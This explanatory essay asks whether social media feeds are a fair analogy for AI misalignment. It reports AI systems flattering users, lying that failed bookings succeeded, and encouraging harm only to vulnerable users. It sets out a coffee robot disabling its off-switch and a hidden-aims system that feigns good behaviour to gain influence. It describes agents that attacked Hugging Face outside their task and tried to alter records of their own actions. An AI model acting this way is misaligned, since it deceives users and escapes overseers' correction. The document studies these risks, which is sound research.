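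User ratings are attractive because they cost the company nothing, but they carry a risk that paid ratings mostly don't. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it. It may have a lot of information about a user, so training on user ratings can teach it what pleases that kind of person.

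### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called sycophancy.

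The update combined several changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even if the main signal doesn't change. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher on the main signal alone, but the flattering reply scores higher overall if the company adds the predicted ratings with a weight above 0.4.

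OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests with a small number of users, tracking their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used the product, and these users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched it.

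By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

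OpenAI trained the model partly on user approval and then tested it partly by measuring approval, so the test was likely to miss a fault that training on approval had caused. An A/B test of autoplay in a social media feed has the same weakness if it measures only viewing time.

The evidence on the cause is weaker than retellings of the episode suggest. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and said only that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It didn't publish a comparison of the same update with and without the new signal. The episode also doesn't show that the update exploited weak will. Many people may have come to dislike the flattery once they had seen enough of it, in which case the first ratings were a poor guide even to short-term preferences.

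OpenAI also reversed the change within days, although the company's own numbers had looked good. This was easier because the flattery was crude. A chatbot that took the woman's side only slightly too often would be much harder to catch.

### Advice that pleases the person asking

Restoring the earlier version didn't get rid of sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and found sycophancy in all kinds of advice. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

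That figure could reflect poor judgment rather than flattery. The forum had judged all of the posters to be at fault, so a model that tossed a coin would also have sided with about half of them. The models' answers to ordinary requests for advice are better evidence. Human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models did so much more often. However, the rates count only replies that clearly took a side, which for a typical model meant 885 of about 3,000.

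Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which the forum had blamed the person asking, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approving replies than after disapproving ones.

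| | Imagined conflict (first experiment) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again for such questions | +13% | +13% |

People in the woman's position would therefore tend to rate the chatbot more highly and be less inclined to ring their brothers. These effects on judgment did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or on whether participants believed a person had written it. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones.

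The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the third experiment was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap may therefore come from people who felt scolded, and the higher ratings show only that people prefer approval to condemnation. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval.

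The studies also measured participants' intentions on the day of the experiment. They didn't check whether participants made up with the other person, or ask them months later which reply they were glad to have had. In the third experiment, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The brother, who never used the chatbot, is the clearest likely loser, so the harm falls partly outside Altman's example, which is about one person's short-term and long-term preferences.

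A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), included the missing neutral option. In it, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice.

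Slightly more than half of people preferred the flattering chatbot even when a neutral one was available. Their reasons suggest that flattery might be rewarded less if developers asked raters which reply was most useful instead of which they preferred. Asking about honesty might not help much, though, because Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described sycophantic chatbots as fair or objective.

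Higher approval doesn't necessarily mean longer use. In the user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an objective chatbot an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. But conversations averaged 3.57 exchanges with the objective chatbot and 3.28 with the sycophantic one, which the researchers treat as similar. Flattering chatbots may therefore differ from compelling feeds, which keep people watching, because users may have little more to say to a chatbot that agrees with everything. These were single discussions, however, and a flattered user might still come back more often.

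### Training models on simulated users

None of these experiments trained a model on approval, so they can't show that such training causes the behaviour. Williams and colleagues did train models this way, using simulated users. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and rated each conversation. The researchers trained the Llama model to write more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, then repeated the process with the new version.

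In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in bad weather. In another setting, users described temptations such as drugs or violence and gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, so it learned to do that. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

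These users were unusually easy to exploit, so the researchers also tried a population in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them.

A hypothetical example shows why training on user approval would favour giving harmful encouragement only to vulnerable users. Suppose most users approve of good advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while the vulnerable 2% approve of good advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

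| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for the vulnerable 2% only | 80.2% |

The last policy scores highest, so a company that tracked average approval would see a gain of about one percentage point and might well call the update an improvement. Pinterest had a similar problem, with overall figures rising while engagement among less committed users fell. A chatbot can do more damage than a ranker here because it writes a new message for each person instead of choosing among existing posts.

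Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original. The remedies the researchers tried also had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect on the therapy-like conversations, even when those examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk people out of booking.

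Williams and colleagues had no real users, and they designed the settings so that exploiting users would earn higher ratings. Their result shows what this kind of training can do when some users reward harmful replies. It doesn't show how many real users would do so, although 2% was enough in the experiments. The training also counted ratings over only one or two exchanges. When the researchers extended this to as many as ten, training became unstable and the models did not become significantly more harmful. They attribute this to the weakness of their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

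Companies may also train models to win over an audience that isn't using the chatbot at all. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each message. The researchers then trained the models on the winning versions and, in a second method, also on the reasons the audience gave. GPT-4o checked the new messages for problems. The results for the second method were:

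| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encourages harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

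The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is for the Qwen model, whose share of posts with disinformation rose from under 2% to nearly 5%. Llama's share fell by 29%, although its posts also became more popular. Across both training methods, results got worse in 18 of the 20 comparisons, so the general direction is clear, but most changes are only a percentage point or two.

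Some of these results fit poorly with the idea that a model gains popularity by giving up honesty. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40% after training, yet the trained pitches beat the untrained ones only 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The simulated audience does seem to reflect real tastes to some extent, since human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

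A newer study gives some reason to think the problem is manageable. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training a model purely to persuade can lead it to misbehave without being told to, and that suitable safeguards can reduce the risk.

### Liking a companion less and missing it more

A month-long study comes closer to testing whether short-term and long-term preferences diverge. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of one model by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user's life, while the coldest was formal and distant.

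The researchers wanted to know whether "wanting" and "liking" would diverge. Psychologists use "wanting" for the drive to seek something out and "liking" for the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A developer who relied on ratings from first conversations would overestimate how much people would like a warm chatbot a month later.

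The warm versions were still ahead after four weeks, though by less, so a developer who waited a month before collecting ratings would also have built a warm chatbot. Collecting ratings later corrects part of the error, but it doesn't remove users' preference for something that brings them no benefit.

Meanwhile, participants grew more attached to the chatbot. Each week they reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and this sadness rose in every group, somewhat faster with the warm versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People who had talked to the warm versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. The researchers classified 23% of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

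That 23% includes people who talked to the cold versions, so warmth can't explain all of it. About one more person in every 23, or roughly four in a hundred, showed this pattern with a warm version than with a cold one. The researchers estimated the increase at one in 11 for people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, compared with those who discussed political topics with a cold one.

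Four weeks of warmth from the chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had talked to the chatbot only once suggests that the political conversations had helped a little and the personal ones hadn't, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the single-conversation and four-week studies. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations mostly made no difference, though one might expect it to deepen attachment.

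The trial supports the complaint that early approval is the wrong proxy. It is weaker evidence that chatbots exploit poor self-control, because the schedule fixed how often people talked, and nobody could stay an hour after planning to stay ten minutes. Sadness at the end of a conversation is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people feel sad when they leave good friends. Kirk and colleagues respond that in a healthy relationship people would feel more understood as they grew more attached, whereas participants in the trial came to feel less understood.

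Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell at the highest, perhaps because people found the warmest version unsettling. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level.

### The "alignment myopia" argument

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind explicitly compared generative AI with social media feeds in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (November 2026). They use "alignment myopia" to mean focusing narrowly on immediate preferences and paying too little attention to later consequences. They think current training methods have this fault because the methods are based on the assumption that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them and society.

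According to Denton and colleagues, recommender systems began by optimising for clicks, views and likes. Researchers and platforms then noticed that these signals often diverged from users' longer-term interests, and turned to long-term value. But they mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, as Pinterest does. Denton and colleagues warn chatbot developers against the same substitution. A company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with monthly retention would be looking further ahead, but it would still be using a proxy for users' interests.

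The paper lists ways sustained AI use might harm people's thinking, relationships, emotional life and sense of self. Its examples include a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually eroded after AI had first made them more productive. The paper argues from a literature review and includes no model training or user study of its own. Its sources range from randomised trials to speculation.

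Some of these harms would arise even without training on approval. A chatbot that drafted every letter perfectly and never flattered anyone could still leave people worse at writing letters, as a calculator does with mental arithmetic. Denton and colleagues accept that training is not the only cause, but argue that it can make such harms worse. The comparison with feeds is closest for flattery and emotional dependence, where the behaviour users rate highly may also be what harms them. It is weaker for lost skills, where users may get exactly the help they asked for and would still want on reflection.

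The problem is hard to fix because studies that follow people for months are slow and expensive, and people's lives change for many reasons besides a chatbot. By the time results arrive, the model has usually been in use for a while. Mowshowitz raised a similar objection to Sora's six-month test. Even with good evidence about the effects of chatbots, a developer still wouldn't know how to score the woman's reply today.

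### What the companies have promised

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to change how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. The second promise is easier to keep, because it only requires the company to act on warnings like those from its expert testers. The first requires measuring long-term satisfaction, which isn't quite the same as benefit. After a month, people in the companion trial were still more satisfied with the warm versions, but they were no healthier.

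Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how its Claude models should behave and addresses the comparison with feeds more directly. It says that Claude should avoid flattery and should not encourage reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. People should return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it provides real value and not out of compulsion. This is close to Altman's standard for feeds. But training still needs a way to tell which replies meet that standard, and a model or rater that sees one conversation has to guess what the user would endorse later.

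OpenAI's most testable promise was Sora's six-month test, but the company announced the end of the app before any member of the public could apply the test. It doesn't appear to have published any survey of whether users of Sora or ChatGPT felt better off.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial of the psychological and social effects of using ChatGPT (linked in a forum post also called *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Denton and colleagues cite a 2025 trial of extended chatbot use, with OpenAI staff among its authors, as evidence that such use can contribute to loneliness and withdrawal. They also cite a 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues. According to its title, people readily follow personal advice from AI "but it does not improve their well-being".

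## How far does the comparison carry over to more capable AI?

The last premise behind Altman's example is that more capable AI would fail people the way feeds do if developers trained it on proxy objectives. People who worry about such AI have several dangers in mind, and feeds resemble some much more than others. The table compares feeds with the kind of system these people fear, which could plan, use tools and act with little supervision.

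| Feature | Do feeds have it? | How more capable AI might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy objective | Yes | Proxies would govern much more than attention |
| Scale | Yes | The system could act, as well as choose what people see |
| Commercial pressure | Yes | Companies would also feel pressure to hand over decisions |
| Harm that is hard to see | Partly | The system might help to hide it |
| Goals of its own | No | Training might produce goals that nobody chose |
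| Planning | Partly | The system could work out new strategies over months |
| Deception | No | The system could mislead the people who check it |
| Resistance to correction | Partly | The system might resist, as well as its owner |

### Where feeds come close

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the trouble with proxies should grow as AI improves. In his example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but it can't use trial and error to learn whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, so the gap between these two kinds of task widens.

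Feeds also operate at a very large scale. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a 2019 argument between Russell and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. Russell argued that Facebook's platform is "super-powerful", though not especially clever, because billions of people spend hours a day on it. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on services with recommender systems, or 100 million years of use every year. If better recommendations would have made that time 1% better, the annual loss is equivalent to a million years of healthy life. The 1% is an assumption, and Vendrov had very little confidence in the figures. A feed's power is also narrow, since it can only choose what people see.

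LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years before the debate, and had stopped using time spent as a criterion about two years before it. He took this to show that people correct bad objectives. Russell thought it proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system in the first place. He added that the feed presumably still had a fixed objective and belonged to a company that maximises profit, so "we cannot switch it off".

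Some evidence supports LeCun. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a Facebook experiment that removed some quality terms, such as those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen within three months.

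So a better feed can be more profitable if the company waits long enough. But companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and a test that short would probably have given the wrong answer in both cases. Waiting also doesn't help with harms that never drive people away.

The harm from feeds is hard to detect, but a feed's ranker won't behave better because researchers are studying it. A more capable AI might recognise that it is being tested and behave better for that reason. Vendrov and Nixon originally blamed recommender systems for damaged relationships and political radicalisation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the evidence was weak, and they came to agree. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom affect well-being or polarisation enough to show up in a typical experiment. The effects may be small,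 or they may take longer to appear than the experiment lasts. In either case, researchers can copy a feed, reorder it and question its users.

### Where they fall short

A ranker turns posts and a user's history into numbers. If X set the weight of a reply to zero, the ranker wouldn't look for another way to get replies, so in that sense it has no goals of its own.

Planning is less clear-cut, because some companies train feeds by reinforcement learning over a whole session. One of the people who wrote the 2019 post argued, in a reply to Shah, that such systems can carry out complex new sequences of actions. Shah thought most of them were better described as repeating what had worked before. His description seems right for the feed that puts a very strong clip at minute nine. The feed could learn this from millions of earlier sessions without planning ahead, whereas a capable planner might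 find a strategy nobody had tried.

A feed can be full of false posts, but the feed itself doesn't deceive anyone. It predicts what users will do, and engineers can check those predictions against what users actually do. Chatbots are already closer to the AI systems people fear, because they can learn to deceive. Researchers trained one on simulated users, and it learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through.

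### The coffee robot

Russell's argument about resistance to correction uses a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, but it can press a button that disables that person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is ε, the robot's expected reward is 1 − ε when it leaves the button alone and 1 when it presses it. Pressing is better however small ε is, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

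LeCun replied that only a very stupid designer would leave out the safeguards. A simple one is a penalty c for pressing the button. If the task is worth V, the robot then presses only when

εV > c.

With a 1% chance of being switched off, a penalty of 0.05 is enough when the task is worth 1 but not when it is worth 10. The designer therefore has to set the penalty high enough for every task and think of every button. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to add each one to the objective.

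LeCun also expected people to add new terms to the objective whenever a problem appeared, as Facebook had done. This assumes that people could still change the objective, which is the point in dispute. Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would acquire resources and defend itself against interference.

A myopic ranker has no equivalent of the robot's button. It can only choose among posts, and it doesn't rank a post higher for making its engineers less likely to retrain it. Resistance to changing feeds comes from people, including shareholders who want the revenue and users who are in the habit of scrolling. That resistance can be strong, but it can be overcome, as Meta's settlement with the American states showed.

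### Lifland's objection and Ladish's reply

Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, thought Altman's example described too mild a problem. He worried most that people wouldn't be able to align a superintelligence with any goal at all. The example suggests that they can, but only with short-term goals. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, replied that Altman was wildly optimistic but had the right target, because aligning a system with a long-term goal is a special case of aligning it with any goal. Lifland answered that the example still gives the wrong impression.

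Ladish's logic is sound. If nobody can give a system any goal, nobody can give it the goal of serving people's long-term wishes. Anyone who achieves what Altman calls alignment must therefore have solved Lifland's problem for at least one goal. But this defends Altman's definition, and Lifland's complaint was about the example. Two different things can go wrong, and feeds illustrate only one of them:

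| | The system pursues its developers' goal | The system pursues something else |
|---|---|---|
| Developers choose a good goal | Success | Lifland's worry |
| Developers choose a bad goal | Feeds | Both faults |

A company can fix its feed just by choosing a better goal for it. When X changes a weight in its ranking formula, the order of posts changes. But choosing a better goal doesn't fix an AI system that doesn't pursue the goal its developers chose.

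Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers have a 90% chance of choosing a good goal for a superintelligence and a 20% chance of getting the system to pursue whatever goal they choose. Their chance of doing both is 18%. Always choosing a good goal would raise this only to 20%, while making the system reliably pursue the chosen goal would raise it to 90%. Someone who learned about alignment from social media feeds might still spend all their effort on choosing the goal.

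The two faults are harder to tell apart in chatbots. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to be helpful, and trained it partly on users' approval. The version that flattered users may have had the good goal of being helpful and failed at it, or it may have successfully pursued a bad goal, which was to do whatever the training rewarded. This question hardly arises for a feed, because its ranking formula is explicit.

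*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that some writers call a recommender system misaligned if it conflicts with social values such as truthfulness, even when it works as its designers wish. Altman's example is fair in that sense, but it isn't evidence about whether people could give a superintelligence a goal.

### Is a feed the easier problem?

Mowshowitz thinks avoiding the misalignment of social media is relatively easy and the general alignment problem is vastly harder. One counterclaim is that nobody, including the user, can say clearly what attention should be optimised for. For example, a feed that leaves out all news about a politician at the user's request doesn't necessarily serve that user well.

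An engineer on Netflix's recommender system made a similar point in reply to Vendrov and Nixon. The engineer wrote that even someone who does this for a living doesn't know how to measure whether recommendations match users' interests. People surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so by that low standard the system is already aligned. And if Netflix recommended what people say they want and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear what the cancellations meant.

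There are also considerable practical obstacles. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of users' survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they account for only about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation. Platforms also struggle to learn which ranking weights would keep people coming back. Experiments can test only a few of the possible combinations, and in ordinary usage data the effect of the weights is mixed up with differences between users. Many users also ignore the controls that would let them tell the feed what they want.

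Feeds therefore look easy to improve but hard to perfect. Vendrov and Nixon guessed in 2019 that about 100 more people working full-time could solve a large part of the problem within a few years. They thought this might solve 1 to 10% of the alignment problem for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), though they could also imagine 0.1% or 90%. That range is too wide to be of much use in judging how much progress on feeds would help.

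Mowshowitz's comparison is still persuasive even if nobody knows what the ideal feed is, because mistakes in a feed are easier to undo than mistakes in more capable AI may be. When YouTube ranked tabloid videos lower, its figures fell for three weeks, and it could have restored the old ranking if they hadn't recovered. AI developers can't rely on trial and error if the system resists correction or if its first serious failure does permanent damage. Yoshua Bengio, another participant in the 2019 debate, suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing misaligned values, while Russell wasn't willing to accept even the remaining risk.

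If Mowshowitz is right that companies know how to align their feeds better but choose not to, their failure is evidence about incentives and doesn't show that alignment is technically hard.

### Losing influence a little at a time

Christiano's essay contains two scenarios, and feeds fit the first one much better. In it, companies, governments and police forces use machine learning to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crime by making crimes harder to report instead of preventing them. For a while, people notice such failures and choose better measures.

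In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", the systems eventually become too complicated for people to repair directly. Repair then becomes another process of trial and error, again aimed at a measurable target, and the many systems pursuing simple goals interfere with it. People do get richer for a time, and experts disagree about whether the trend is good or bad, so there may be no moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong.

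Feeds resemble the early part of this story. YouTube replaced clicks with a combination of clicks and watch time in 2012, and other platforms have since added surveys and measures of quality. Each change dealt with a fault in the previous proxy, and companies usually judged the change by another proxy. But feeds haven't reached the later part, because people can still understand the ranking formula and force a company to change it.

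*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people might lose that ability without any AI seeking power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need people's labour and thought. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI replaced most workers, companies and governments would need people less. People would also find it harder to steer them, because people would have less money to spend and nothing to gain from threatening to strike.

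In discussing culture, Kulveit and colleagues write that A/B tests and recommendation algorithms have already made content increasingly addictive, and they expect AI to find people's psychological weaknesses more efficiently. People have slowly learned to be wary of spam and social media addiction, but they would have less time to adapt if change came faster. Video creators already cater to the quirks of recommendation algorithms, and as AI made up more of the audience, they might cater mainly to AI.

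Yet today's platforms still need people to watch their feeds, and advertisers need those people to have money. This dependence protects users, but Kulveit and colleagues expect it to disappear. In the two-system model of a visit, users quit once the feed leaves them worse off than staying away, which limits how badly a platform can treat them. If AI shopping agents made most purchases and read most advertisements, the platform would lose little when a person left, so it would have little reason to keep that person happy. Feeds illustrate how software can exploit a bad incentive, but not what happens when companies no longer need people.

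Kulveit and colleagues think this outcome could occur even if every AI system did what its designers intended. A complete solution to Lifland's problem could leave theirs unsolved, because each system might be helping its owner rely less on people in order to compete.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That is questionable, because people who lost their jobs might vote for restrictions long before they became powerless, and companies might invest less if their customers had no money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, so people's political power might shrink along with their economic power.

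Christiano goes further in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He imagines people delegating their work to roughly 100 billion AI workers. People could not easily reverse this, because by then AIs would be doing almost everything in the world and wouldn't want it reversed. Feeds offer no precedent for this scenario, because it requires AI systems with wishes about their own future.

### An AI with hidden aims

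Feeds are least like the systems in Christiano's second scenario. Training searches through a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. Suppose training finds a system that understands its situation and seeks influence for its own sake. Scoring well would help it gain influence, so it would do well under almost any training objective. Developers couldn't distinguish it by its score from a system with the goal they intended. It might make itself useful for years, then turn against them during a war or a major cyberattack, when nobody could stop it.

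Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such a system. One reason to expect it is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. One reason for hope is that training changes a system gradually, so the system might acquire roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending.

The remedies for feeds would be little use here. A better proxy still rewards a system that is only pretending, and a test for good behaviour may favour whichever system is best at appearing good. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents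 did so despite recognising that this was outside their task. They seemed mainly to be looking for clues about how the scoring worked, and agents in the same group looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, so this was planning and concealment in pursuit of a score rather than of an unrelated aim.

Christiano doesn't sharply distinguish a proxy that breaks down completely from a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. Like a feed, an agent that cheats to get a high score pursues the number at the expense of what it was meant to measure, but a feed can't work out who is checking it or what they will look for.

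### Asking people what they want

One clear advantage of newer systems over feeds is that a language model can now discuss people's long-term goals with them in ordinary language. Vendrov and Nixon imagined a recommender system that worked this way in 2019. People would describe goals such as getting fit or spending more time with friends, and the system would adjust its suggestions to match. They also suggested sending users a monthly summary of how they had spent their time, so that users could say how they would rather divide it. Cunningham and colleagues also saw reason to think that generative AI could provide better measures of quality and new kinds of user control.

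The man in bed could tell a language model that he wants to watch for only ten minutes because he has to be up at six. A system that only predicts clicks can't use that information, but the language model could ask whether he wants to allow exceptions and remind him of his answer at ten past eleven. It could also ask the law student why she has given up all leisure until June, and point out that she might study better after half an hour of rest.

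But a system that understands what people want won't necessarily act on it, because training rewards what the system does with its understanding. Suppose that at ten past eleven the system can either remind the man of his plan or offer him another clip. On average, the reminder leads to one more minute of viewing and the clip leads to twenty. If developers train the system on viewing time, it will learn to offer the clip, even if it could describe his plan perfectly. Its understanding might make things worse, because if it has inferred that he is dreading a meeting the next morning, it can choose a clip that takes his mind off the meeting.

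Vendrov and Nixon saw this danger in their own proposal. A system that can reduce the anger in a feed can also increase it, and one that has information about people's long-term goals can become deeply involved in their lives. They also worried that a feed that seemed to understand its users would make people trust AI too much, which would be dangerous if the methods that worked for feeds failed on more capable systems.

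Training on people's considered judgments instead of viewing time would be an improvement, but Shah described several ways it could fail. A company might collect thousands of these judgments and train a model to predict the rest, but the model might then give high scores to harmful posts unlike any in its training data. If most of the judgments came from people who disapproved of mindless fun, the feed would become useless to everyone who wanted some. If users could ask for anything in plain language, they might ask for proof that their political opponents are terrible.

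*Aligning AI Teams*, a paper from November 2026, describes an experiment that separates noticing harm from acting on it. AI agents are given 359 news articles, 46% of them labelled as misinformation, and asked to build a recommender system that picks 50 articles from a new set of 90. The agents have a safety goal of at most 5% misinformation among the 50 and a business goal of at least 5 million views.

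They can't achieve both. Even the 50 most-viewed articles have only about 4.3 million views in total, and 72% of those articles are misinformation. The safety goal also seems impossible on its own, because half of the 90 articles are misinformation, so any list of 50 must include at least five misinformation articles, or 10%.

The researchers record whether the agents test the finished system and discover the harm and, if they do, whether they try to fix it, deflect responsibility, rationalise it or ignore it. A click predictor couldn't do any of these things. An agent could also tell whoever set the goals that no recommender system can meet them.
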